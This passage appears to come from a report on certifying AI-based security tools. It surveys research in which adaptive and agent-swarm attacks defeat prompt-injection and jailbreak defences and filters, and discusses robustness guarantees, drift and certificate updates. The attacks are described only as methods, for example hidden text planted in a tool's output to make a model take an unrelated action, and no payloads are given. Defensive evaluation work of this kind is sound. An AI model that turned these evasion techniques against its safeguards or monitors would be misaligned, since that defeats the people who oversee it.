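Cylance sent out a patch within three days and declared the problem fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop this particular bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the model's remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It also expected the researchers' method to work on other companies' machine-learning products. Its warning has no CVE number, the identifier that vulnerability databases use, so a buyer searching by CVE number would not have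 found it.

Academic defences had a similar record. Researchers defeated six of the nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference months before the conference took place (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023, *RS-Del*). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented all 13 of the newer defences, from leading conferences, that they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers of these defences had known about the problem and tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they had not tried hard enough or had tried the wrong attacks. No single strategy would have defeated every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks could not be automated.

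Five years later, researchers could automate much of this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own safety rules. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Their automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to choose the next text. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

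Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These four show the range of designs:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
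| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to filter out attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a hidden task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

On fixed tests, attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, also let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks.

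Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. The filters still have some value against unsophisticated attackers. Making the filters stricter would not have been an easy fix, because many of the successful texts looked ordinary, and a filter that caught them would also have flagged much harmless text.

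### Newer defences

Retests in 2026 gave less uniform results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attacked PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again, this time on a small open model. The attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time, still far more often than attacks in fixed tests.

Defences may last longer if they depend on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as the record of where a piece of text came from. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for this approach, and an experiment in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a language model, using more than 20,000 attacks across nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked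 each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

By the $3/n$ rule, that would put the success rate below 0.02%, but only for attacks like those this attacker produced. The task also suited the filter, because a programmer can check an answer for a known password much more easily than for harmful advice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a wider test of defences that sit outside the model and control what it may do, with attackers who know the defence's rules. The paper leaves open whether such defences would withstand these attacks.

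The models themselves have also become more resistant to attack. Attacks carried over from a large public contest work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). These Google DeepMind researchers then tried a stronger attacker. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model carries out a task with software tools, and hid text in one tool's output to make the model take an unrelated action. Sixteen AI agents worked on each scenario, sharing 320 attempts and notes on what had worked.

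Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models, resisted in 87 of the 100 scenarios over the first 150 attempts but in only 66 over all 320, so the agents broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts and another 21 in the remaining 170. If the agents had not been learning, they should have broken about the same number or fewer in the later attempts, because they would already have broken the easiest scenarios.

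The experiment tested only the models, because the researchers switched off Google's additional protections. Most of the actions were also harmless, such as logging a health reading, and a model might refuse harmful actions more often. The other models still did much worse. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, each resisted attack in only one scenario.

### Mathematical guarantees

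Testing can establish only a lower limit on a detector's worst-case error, because somebody may find an attack the testers missed. Certified robustness gives an upper limit, using a mathematical proof that no change within a stated range can alter the detector's verdict on a given file. "Certified" here refers to the proof, not to approval by a certification body.

The most widely used method is randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave a rigorous basis in image classification. The software makes many copies of an input, randomly alters each one, classifies them all and chooses the class with the most votes. The random alterations mask a small change by an attacker, so that change can shift only a limited share of the votes.

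Huang and colleagues adapted the method to malware by deleting bytes at random. Suppose the software deletes each byte with probability $p$, and the attacker has replaced $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, all the replaced bytes disappear, and the copy is one that the original file could also have produced. The share of copies that the classifier calls malicious can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. If that share was $m$ for the original file, the majority still says "malicious" as long as

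$$m - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $p = 0.995$ and a unanimous vote ($m = 1$), this holds for up to 138 bytes. The same limit applies when the attacker inserts or deletes bytes, although the proof is harder. The software estimates $m$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

More deletion gives a wider guarantee but leaves the classifier less to work with:

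| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median guaranteed change | As a share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary detector) | 98.9% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.03% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.2% |

Surprisingly, a classifier can work on 0.5% of a file, but its error rate more than triples, from 1.1% to 3.5%. On a second collection of files, a guarantee of only 68 bytes lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. The researchers could widen the guarantee for malicious files to a median of 582 bytes by requiring fewer votes for a malicious verdict. The method also needs about a thousand runs of the model per file, which would be a heavy load for a laptop.

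A guarantee of 128 bytes covers more than $10^{606}$ possible variants of a 10-kilobyte file, far more than any laboratory could test. But an attacker doesn't have to stay within 128 bytes. Malware has to run, but it doesn't have to look like the original file, so adding thousands of bytes may not hinder the attacker at all. When Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting the changes, four of them produced files well outside the guaranteed range. The smoothed detector still resisted four of the six attacks better than the ordinary one did, but this is an experimental result that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee also covers only whether a verdict stays the same, not whether it is correct. If the detector misses the original file, the proof shows that it will also miss variants within the guaranteed range.

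A newer detector has a similar problem that is harder to see. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes each program by 2,381 measurements and guarantees that the verdict will stay the same if those measurements shift by less than a certain distance. That distance is 0.23 in the paper's worked example, but this doesn't tell a buyer how much of the program an attacker could change before the guarantee stops applying. The paper's formula also comes from a theory that assumes random noise on every measurement, whereas the detector blanks out some measurements and adds noise to only a tenth of the rest, so the proof probably doesn't carry over.

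The experiments do not settle the matter either. When Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a single automatic tool, the unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of it, and the protected one caught 99.86%. The protected detector did clearly better only when the researchers added random noise, which does not adapt to the detector.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) starts instead from what attackers cannot freely change. If attackers can add things to a program but can't remove what makes it work, adding things won't help them evade a detector whose score never falls in response. This guarantee is more useful because it holds no matter how many bytes they add. However, it depends on correctly identifying what attackers can't change. The practical version of the system learns this from examples of past attacks, so a new kind of attack could break the assumption.

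The prospects look worse for prompt filters. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculated guarantees for language-model detectors on 50 harmful prompts. At two of the detection thresholds, the average guaranteed change was zero, so the proof did not cover replacing even one word. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain why in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). Research on images usually assumed that the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, which gave researchers a defined set of changes to prove guarantees about. An attacker can send a language model any text, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful.

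### Stating the attacker's budget

If no test can rule out every attack and no proof covers the changes that real attackers make, a certifier can still report how much effort the product withstood. For version 7.2 of the invented malware detector, the statement might read:

Three specialists worked for 20 days with a private copy of the product, its documentation, its scores and a named AI model. They tried to disguise 50 malicious programs, with up to 10,000 attempts for each. They got four programs past the detector, the first after six days. The detector's threshold gave a false alarm rate of 0.1% throughout.

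This covers the four rows of the attacker table, plus time, tools and the result, so a customer can compare it with the attackers they expect. The certifier should also report results for several budgets, as Kurakin and colleagues did for 150 and 320 attempts, because a single figure doesn't show how quickly resistance declines as the budget grows.

Evaluators of AI models already work this way. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a tester from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured models' safeguards by the time needed to break them. One model's safeguards took about five hours to break for a narrow group of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. A buyer who read only that experts had broken every model would miss these differences.

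The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from FAR.AI, a research organisation, instead estimates the average monetary cost of finding a general jailbreak by random search. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts. For models that none of the attempts broke, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. One way to calculate such a bound can be seen in the $3/n$ rule. If 1,000 independent random attempts all fail, the rule puts the success rate at 0.3% or less, so an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average. At an invented price of $2 per attempt, that would cost about $670. An expert who chose the attempts well would probably pay less.

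Some researchers would not accept a budget as evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure in the way encryption is if a day on a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it. Rando and colleagues report the opposing view that making attacks less likely to succeed may be enough in practice. The high cost of an attack protects customers if each attacker has to pay it, but if one group pays and then sells the method, every customer is exposed to anyone who can afford the resale price. The stated budget should therefore match that of the richest attacker likely to target the product, even if the typical customer expects only petty criminals.

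A further objection is that the results depend on who does the testing, so a vendor who wanted a good certificate could hire a mediocre team. There is strong evidence for this dependence. In one part of the 2025 retest, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The 2026 retest of PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign reached at most 50%, although the 2025 team had reached between 71% and 96% on other models. Cylance's staff succeeded in half of the cases and outside researchers in most.

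The attack potential score in Common Criteria addresses part of the objection. Because it rates the attack a team found, another laboratory can repeat the attack and check the points. A weak team and a strong team that find the same attack should give it similar scores. But the method helps much less when a team finds nothing, because nobody can then tell whether the product is strong or the search was poor. One way to check the teams' skill would be for the certification body to give each team an older product with known weaknesses, without saying what they are, and publish how many the team found.

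### When skilled attacks become cheaper

An attack potential score also depends on when it is calculated. The six-week attack on the invented detector scored 14 points, 6 of them because it needed an expert. If an AI model now lets a moderately skilled person do the same work in the same time, expertise counts for 3 points, the total falls to 11, and the detector no longer passes at AVA_VAN.3.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the best evidence on how quickly this is happening. It reported in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete unaided was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. If the length doubles every four months, for example, it grows eightfold in a year. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would need and, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, requires a model to succeed 80%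 of the time. AISI admits that these figures predict performance inexactly, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

These tasks involve hacking in general, so the trend doesn't directly show how much easier it has become to evade a detector. The DeepMind experiment is more relevant. The table shows, for each attacking model, in how many of the 100 scenarios each defending model withstood 150 attempts.

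| Defender | Attacked by 3.6 Flash | By 3.7 Flash | By 3.8 Flash | By 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

A certifier who tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with the first three attackers would have reported that it resisted about three-quarters of the time, with little variation between attackers. When Argon attacked it with the same number of attempts, it resisted only 34% of the time. Similarly, a certifier who tested Argon with only the three Flash models would have thought it almost unbreakable. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke it in about 3% of scenarios, and Argon broke itself in 13%.

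Other results from AISI suggest that such an advantage spreads fairly quickly. In 2026 it found that recent open models, which attackers can run without a provider watching, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. It also found that measured ability rises when evaluators let a model use more computing power, so a test run with little computing power can make a product look stronger than it is. In February it introduced an automated attack that finds general jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The only feedback the attack needs is whether the filter flagged each attempt, so hiding the filter's scores from attackers may not help much.

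Defenders also gain from better AI. AISI reported in December 2025 that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* attributed such gains mainly to the effort and money companies put into safeguards, not to the models' greater ability. A newer product may therefore deserve a better score than its predecessor. But a product that a customer already owns does not benefit until its vendor improves it, and meanwhile its attackers can switch to the latest model.

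A score for resistance to attack should therefore include a date and the name of the strongest tool the testers used. If the attack is automated, a laboratory can keep the test set-up and rerun it whenever a more capable model comes out. This would cost much less than a new evaluation, but it would miss the attacks that, at least in 2025, only people found.

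## Changes in the mix of threats after testing

The third premise of the aviation argument is that test conditions represent conditions of use, so aircraft engineers can rely on a test result for years. A malware detector is used on the files that reach its customers, and criminals and ordinary software companies keep changing those files. The detector's error rates can therefore change even if no attacker has ever studied it.

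### Three ways the conditions change

Suppose that a detector catches 99% of type A attacks and 60% of type B attacks, and that type A makes up 80% of attacks when the laboratory tests it. The overall detection rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 91.2\%$$

A year later, criminals have moved towards type B, and type A makes up only 40% of attacks:

$$0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.60 = 75.6\%$$

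The miss rate has nearly tripled, from 8.8% to 24.4%, although the product is unchanged and catches each type of attack as well as before. If the certificate listed the miss rate for each type, customers could calculate the overall rate for their own mix of attacks.

Nobody can calculate the overall detection rate from the certificate if attacks include a type the laboratory never tested. If a new type C makes up 20% of attacks, A and B make up 40% each, and the detector catches only 10% of C, the overall rate is 65.6%, but the certificate doesn't include the detection rate for C needed to calculate it.

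Harmless activity also changes, which affects the false alarm rate. *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on traffic from a private industrial 5G network. When the devices' connections varied in harmless ways, with no attack in the data, the false alarm rate rose from 3.5–4.9% to 8.0–9.2%.

| Change | Example | Test result that no longer holds |
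|---|---|---|
| The shares of known attack types shift | Criminals move from type A to type B | The overall detection rate, but not the rate for each type |
| A new type appears | Fake videos made from a single photograph | The overall detection rate, with no measured rate for the new type |
| Harmless activity changes | A company installs new accounting software | The false alarm rate |

A single overall score can hide these changes. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt injection filters on unfamiliar subject matter. One filter missed far more attacks in text about programming but raised few false alarms. Another still caught the attacks in that text but flagged too much harmless legal text. In *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026), a model's score for telling attacks from harmless traffic rose over time from 0.773 to 0.908, but its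 score for recognising reconnaissance, in which an intruder maps a network, fell from 0.458 to 0.093.

### Drift and deliberate evasion

These three changes are forms of drift, a change over time in threats or harmless activity that makes earlier test results unrepresentative. An adaptive attacker instead targets one particular product. A laboratory can measure drift by collecting newer attacks, but it has to attack the product to measure its resistance to an adaptive attacker.

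It is often impossible to tell which of the two has occurred. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists several reasons why malware changes. Its developers fix bugs, add features and disguise the code to avoid detection, and the tools and libraries they use get updated. Suppose a detector misses a file it would have caught a year ago, and analysts find that the criminals have encrypted part of the code. The criminals could have produced the same file by trying to hide from antivirus software in general or by testing variants against this product until one passed.

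Comparing products gives a clue. If rival detectors still catch the file, the attacker may have worked on this one. But evasions often carry over from one product to another. Even under research conditions, the main causes of drift in malware detectors are not well understood, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*

For most published measurements, researchers trained a detector on old data and tested it on later attacks. The attackers could hardly have adapted to a detector that existed only in a laboratory or did not exist yet. These studies therefore mostly measure drift, and a commercial product that attackers can buy may do worse.

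### How TESSERACT exposed inflated results

By 2018, researchers had reported scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. The score was F1, which combines the detection rate $R$ with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed that test design had inflated such results. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and rebuilt two well-known detectors. In the usual test, researchers shuffle all the apps, train on nine-tenths of them, test on the rest, and repeat this until every app has been in the test set. Because malware comes in families, the shuffled training data probably contain a relative of almost every malicious app in the test set, including relatives that appeared later. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with training on apps from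 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Detector | F1, shuffled test | F1, time-ordered test |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Missed malware accounted for most of the errors. Over the two test years, DREBIN's precision averaged 75%, but its detection rate averaged only 48%.

The study set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
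- The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android.

The last rule matters because precision rises with the share of malware. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

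Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a measure of decay called Area Under Time (AUT), which averages a score over $N$ test periods:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})}{2}$$

Here $f(x_k)$ is the score in period $k$. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months has the same AUT, 0.6, as one that scores 0.6 every month, although the steady detector scores twice as high in the fourth month. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the score in the worst period and the share of the initial score that remains. These are 0.3 and 33% for the declining detector, and 0.6 and 100% for the steady one.

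Even time-ordered tests can give conflicting results. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared results on two widely used collections of Android apps covering the same period and found striking discrepancies. The measured decay in a detector's performance therefore depends on who collected the apps and how, as well as on the detector.

### Recent measurements of decay

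*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Android experiment with 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. *Moirae* (2026) tested older Android detectors alongside a new one.

Researchers have also measured decay in other kinds of product. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) covers fake videos of people's faces, which a fraudster might feed into a bank's face check. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracks detectors of AI-generated images, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracks a jailbreak detector using data from 2023. *PhishingHook* (2025) covers detectors of fraudulent programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

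| Detector of | Study | Measure | Early result | Late result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | Kamol and colleagues | F1 of one typical model | 0.92 | 0.36 | 2014 to 2018–2025 |
| Android malware | *Moirae* | Accuracy of one older detector | 92.5% | 61.5% | 2017 to 2021 |
| Deepfake videos | Richings and colleagues | Detection rate | 98.7% | 64.2% | About six months |
| AI-generated images | *The Synthetic Media Shift* | Detection rate of one specialised detector | 74.7% | 39.3% | Early 2023 to late 2025 |
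| Jailbreaks | Piet and colleagues | Detection rate | 99.8% | 94.5% | Nine months |
| Fraudulent blockchain programs | *PhishingHook* | AUT of three models | Not applicable | 0.79–0.89, with a slight decline | Nine months |

Other studies found similar declines in detectors of network intrusions (*MAWIFlow Benchmark*, 2025) and of the domain names that malware generates automatically (*DRIFT*, 2026). But the speed of decline varies widely between products.

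The decline isn't always steady either. Some of the models that Kamol and colleagues trained on 2013 apps did better on apps from 2018 to 2025 than on those from 2016 and 2017, though far worse than on apps from 2014. Harmless apps had also changed more since 2013 than malicious ones had.

The deepfake result reflects several changes at once. About half of the fakes in the newer test were avatars, videos generated from a single still image, and the older training data contained none. The remaining fakes came from different software than the older ones. The real videos also differed between the two collections. A model trained on the newer collection wrongly flagged 24% of the real videos in the older one, compared with 0.3% of those in the newer one. Real videos had not become more advanced, so differences in the people filmed or the recordings probably explain part of the gap.

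*Moirae* reports that its detector, which uses AI agents to run and examine each app, avoided most of this decay. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% without any training on old apps. However, a recent language model was probably trained on text that describes malware from 2021. If so, the test broke TESSERACT's first rule. The detection rate also fell to about 77% in 2021, because some malware did nothing harmful while the agents were watching.

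### Noticing drift in service

A detector can withhold its verdict on files that look unfamiliar. In conformal rejection, the method studied in *Transcending Transcend* (2020), the software measures how unusual a new file looks compared with known examples of its assigned class. If the detector classifies a file as harmless but only 3 of 1,000 known harmless programs look as unusual, the software withholds the verdict and passes the file to an analyst. In that study, rejections rose year by year, which was a sign of drift.

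Rejection takes a lot of staff time. When Pendlebury and colleagues added it to DREBIN, AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but the classifier rejected 10,283 apps, about 14% of the test set. MaMaDroid rejected fewer apps, and its AUT fell slightly. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store and that an average company can examine about 80 by hand. At that volume, rejecting 14% would leave 1,400 apps a day to examine.

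The method also flags only samples that look unusual. *FARM* (2026), which sorts malware into families, flagged only about a third of the newer samples from known families as drift. It still put most of them in the right family, so a missing flag often did no harm. But if new malware closely resembles an ordinary program, the detector will classify it as harmless with high confidence, and no analyst will see it.

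Score monitoring looks at the whole stream of inputs. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares a histogram of the model's recent outputs with an earlier one. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two histograms match:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose that 90% of scores were low, 8% medium and 2% high during testing ($q$), and that the shares are now 80%, 17% and 3% ($p$). The divergence is about 0.046. A statistical test shows whether chance could explain it.

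This works without knowing which events were attacks, but it mostly reflects harmless activity. In the earlier example of a network with 10 million events a day and 100 attacks, if the detector began to miss half of the attacks, only about 50 of the 10 million scores would change, while a new accounting program could shift thousands.

A stable false alarm rate does not show that a product still detects attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, retrained a model on data from 2017. On data from 2019, the model kept its false alarm rate but could no longer detect the anomalies.

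### Attacks that nobody discovers

The most direct check is to compare the detector's decisions with the correct answers, but these are often available only later. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how such delays affect the monitoring of a mental-health classifier. When the correct answers were available immediately, an alarm went off soon after precision had dropped by more than 5%. With a one-month delay, no alarm went off during the roughly 34-day simulation. Monitors that didn't need the correct answers gave no reliable warning either, although precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

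*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains when waiting for late labels is enough to correct an estimate of a model's performance. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and the correct label, the estimate is only out of date. If either one affects which labels arrive, the estimate is biased. Estimates for security products are biased in this way because analysts investigate what the product flags and rarely look at what it lets through.

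The table shows a hypothetical detector before and after drift. The new attacks are harder for the detector to catch and harder for investigators to discover afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 700 |
| Missed | 100 | 300 |
| Missed but discovered later | 20 | 15 |
| True detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| Measured detection rate | 900/920 = 97.8% | 700/715 = 97.9% |

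The measured rate rises slightly while the true rate falls by 20 percentage points. Waiting longer won't help if nobody ever discovers the other 285 attacks.

Examining a random sample of unflagged events would remove the bias, but attacks are too rare for this to be practical. If the detector on the network with 10 million daily events missed 25 attacks a day, an analyst who checked 1,000 random unflagged events every day would find a missed attack about once every 400 days.

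The decay studies have a similar weakness. Kamol and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. Pendlebury and colleagues used the same thresholds. Both studies therefore treat malware as harmless if no antivirus product has ever recognised it, so the true miss rates could be higher than the reported ones.

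For jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues partly solved this problem by testing what an attack does. Their monitor separates the possible jailbreak in a suspicious prompt from the question and attaches it to other questions that the model should refuse. If the model gives harmful answers, the jailbreak works, so the monitor can detect jailbreaks that nobody has seen before. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while a detector that the team kept retraining missed 0.2%. But the monitor caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector had missed.

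### Why nobody can write the domain in advance

An operational design domain deals with changing conditions by setting limits that people can check. For example, a crew can ignore the runway sign reader when visibility falls below the limit approved for the device. A vendor could likewise state that its detector is approved for malware types known in March 2026, but the customer can't avoid other attacks and often can't tell when one has arrived. The vendor also can't list next year's attacks, because some depend on tools and ideas that don't exist yet.

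Harmless activity is much more predictable than attacks because it mostly does not adapt to the tool. A company knows which programs it uses and when it plans to replace them, and an engineer can list the ways in which a factory's wireless connections normally vary. A certificate could therefore state the harmless conditions under which the product's false alarm rate holds. The customer could ask for new measurements before changing those conditions, but neither step would make the detection rate more reliable.

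### Time-ordered tests, expiry dates and retests

A certifier can at least apply TESSERACT's rules by testing a fixed model only on attacks that first appeared after its training ended. This requires dated samples, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks have no usable dates, and that data collected at a single moment can't show drift however researchers divide them. To avoid waiting a year for results, the laboratory could test last year's version of the product on this year's attacks. This would measure how quickly a similar model's performance declines, although next year's attacks may change faster or slower.

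A certifier could use that rate to set an expiry date. Suppose a certificate requires a detection rate of at least 90%, the new version starts at 98%, and earlier versions lost between 0.5 and 2 percentage points a month. At those rates, the new version would fall to 90% after 4 to 16 months, so a cautious certifier would set the certificate to expire after four.

Different products would need very different expiry dates. The jailbreak detector lost about 0.6 points a month, while the deepfake detector lost nearly 6. At a steady pace, the deepfake detector would have fallen from 98.7% to 90% in about six weeks. But its decline may not have been steady, since a new type of deepfake, such as avatars, can become popular very quickly. Expiry dates work best when the decline is gradual, and they assume that the vendor does not retrain the model, since that would change the product.

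A drift alarm should trigger a retest when the mix of threats changes suddenly. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a suitable monitor, which tracks the mix of incoming attacks rather than judging individual prompts. It signals when the mix has changed enough to justify recalibrating the filter or adding a new source to the filter's known attack sources. A certifier could require a retest within, say, 30 days of such a signal. The certificate would have to fix the alarm's threshold in advance, since a vendor that pays for retests has a reason to set it high.

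Alarms and expiry dates work better together. An alarm can trigger an early retest when the change in threats is visible, and an expiry date forces a retest even when the product has been missing attacks unnoticed. The retest should use attacks found by means other than the product, such as investigations of break-ins and alerts from rival products. If the laboratory collected its samples from the product's own alerts, the product would score close to 100% however many attacks it had missed.

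## Keeping a certificate valid through frequent updates

The fourth premise of the aviation argument is that the product in service is the one the authority approved. This premise suits equipment whose software may stay the same for years. A malware detector left unchanged for a year would miss much of the malware written since, so vendors update their detectors frequently. A certifier therefore has to decide which updates a vendor can make without invalidating the certificate.

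### Four kinds of update

The invented detector, version 7.2, has parts that change at different speeds. The frequencies here are plausible rather than measured.

| What changes | How often | What the change can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and signatures that describe known attacks | Daily | Verdicts on the files or behaviour that match them |
| The detection model | Monthly | Any verdict |
| The program's code | Every month or two, plus urgent patches | The product's own security, and what the model receives as input |
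| Another company's language model, if the product uses one | When that company decides | Any answer or action that depends on it |

A vendor that adds a file's fingerprint to its signatures knows exactly which file the update will block. The effects of retraining a model are much harder to predict, and the model can start missing malware it used to catch even if its overall detection rate improves. Suppose the old model catches 980 of 1,000 malware test files and the new one catches 985. The new model may catch 15 of the 20 files that the old one missed but miss 10 that the old one caught.

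A code patch can also change what the product detects. If the vendor fixes how the program unpacks compressed files, the model receives different input and may give different verdicts, even without retraining.

The vendor has least control over a language model that another company runs. A response agent might send each alert to such a model and act on the answer. The vendor can often request a fixed version, but providers eventually retire old versions, and the vendor then has to move to a model whose training it knows little about. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may not cover a general-purpose model from another company. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July, the act covers remote processing designed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility.

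### Nine models and 273 rule sets later

Suppose the vendor gives version 7.2 to the laboratory on 1 January, and the evaluation takes nine months. The vendor keeps retraining the model every month and changing the rules every day.

| Date | Models since the evaluated one | Rule sets since the evaluated one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January: evaluation starts | 0 | 0 |
| 1 October: certification body issues the certificate | 9 | 273 |
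| Five years later: certificate expires | 69 | About 2,100 |

By the day the certificate appears, no customer with automatic updates is still running the version of the detector that the laboratory tested. Even if the evaluation took only a month, the certified version would be one model and 30 rule sets behind, and only an evaluation that took less than a day could keep up with the rules.

Armed forces have an extreme version of this problem. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026) describes platforms that governments buy over 10 to 20 years, carrying software that needs patches every few weeks and AI models that may need updates within hours. It calls this mismatch the lifecycle paradox. Under incremental certification, assessors re-examine only what has changed, and the paper calls for a working form of it between 2027 and 2029.

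### The patch dilemma

Suppose a researcher finds a buffer overflow in the part of version 7.2 that reads PDF files, and the vendor fixes it in version 7.2.1. A hospital whose contract requires certified software must either stay on 7.2, which has a valid certificate but a publicly known vulnerability, or install 7.2.1, which fixes the vulnerability but has not been examined by any laboratory. Patel counts this dilemma among the failures that come from the Common Criteria model itself.

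The conflict is explicit in the EU's rules for EUCC, its Common Criteria scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists a change that resolves an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires a re-evaluation. But the Cyber Resilience Act obliges manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay. The Commission has reason to be cautious, since a hurried fix to a security function can introduce another flaw. Even so, the hospital should nearly always install the patch, because the existing flaw is certain and a new one is only a possibility. A buyer can avoid the dilemma by requiring "the certified version with all later security patches" in the contract.

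### How existing schemes handle changes

Common Criteria has procedures, called assurance continuity, for carrying a certificate over from one product version to the next. Under EUCC, the vendor sends the certification body an impact analysis report, which describes each change, the evidence it affects and its effect on assurance. If the certification body judges the changes minor, it adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate. If it judges them major, the laboratory re-evaluates the product but reuses any earlier results that still apply.

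A vendor can also have its patching procedure assessed during the original evaluation. It may then release some patches before anyone outside the company has examined them, as the consolidated regulation from EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, sets out:

| Patch | What happens within five working days |
|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the evaluated part | The vendor reports it, and the certificate stays the same |
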